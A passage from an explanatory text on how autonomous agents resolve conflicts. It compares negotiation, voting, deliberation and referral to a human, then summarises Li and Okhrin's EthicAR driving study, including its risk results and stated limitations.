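| Negotiation | Each user's preferences and the facts disclosed | About a second for two robots with few conditions | Talks end and the fallback rule decides | Neither side gives way |
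| Voting | Ballots, or models of how people would vote | Long to prepare, but quick to apply | A stored result still works, but a live vote fails | Cycles or outvoted minorities |
| Deliberation | A description of the case and reasons for each option | Several rounds of messages | Discussion stops without a decision | Agents agree because they share a bias |
| Referral to a human | A clear summary of the options | Seconds or minutes, and longer if many agents ask | No answer arrives | The answer is late, or the person is badly informed |

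### Avoiding the dilemma

In the example from Sidorenko and colleagues, the middle car could avoid a crash when the gaps were 12 and 10 metres, but not when they were 5 and 7 metres. The ten extra metres of road, about half a second's travel, removed the dilemma, so nobody had to decide whose car mattered more.

Li and Okhrin (2025) argue in *Learning to Drive Ethically* that the focus on extreme dilemmas distracts from everyday decisions, such as how closely to follow another car and when to let a pedestrian cross. They trained a simulated car called EthicAR on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo. It learned to drive efficiently while keeping an ethical cost below a limit. This cost combined the average risk to road users, the worst possible harm and the differences in risk between road users. Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by its estimated harm.

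In one scene, the car follows a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. A version without the ethical cost tries to overtake and leaves very little space. EthicAR stays behind, so it never has to choose between hitting the cyclist and hitting an oncoming car.

Li and Okhrin tested the trained cars on 75 new scenes. The table gives the average risks under the strictest cost limit they tried. The selfish version counted only risks to itself.

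| Version | Risk to others | Risk to the car itself |
|---|---|---|
| No ethical cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| EthicAR, selfish | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| EthicAR, ethical | 0.071 | 0.029 |

The ethical version reduced the risk to others by about 82% and to itself by about 65%. Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others also protects the car. That was true at this limit, but at the loosest limit the selfish version's risk to itself was lower (0.025 against 0.031).

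They also counted critical cases, in which a collision was less than two seconds away and the risk to others was above 0.25. The ethical version had three, far fewer than the version without the ethical cost. The paper's later version, *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, reports 25–45% fewer conflicts, with similar rates of task success and changes of no more than 5% in comfort measures.

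These results support the idea that careful driving prevents most dilemmas but do not prove it, because neither version counted situations in which every option would harm someone. The first version also assumed that the car's sensors gave it accurate information about everyone nearby. In fog or heavy rain, a car would notice some dangers later and have fewer ways to avoid them.
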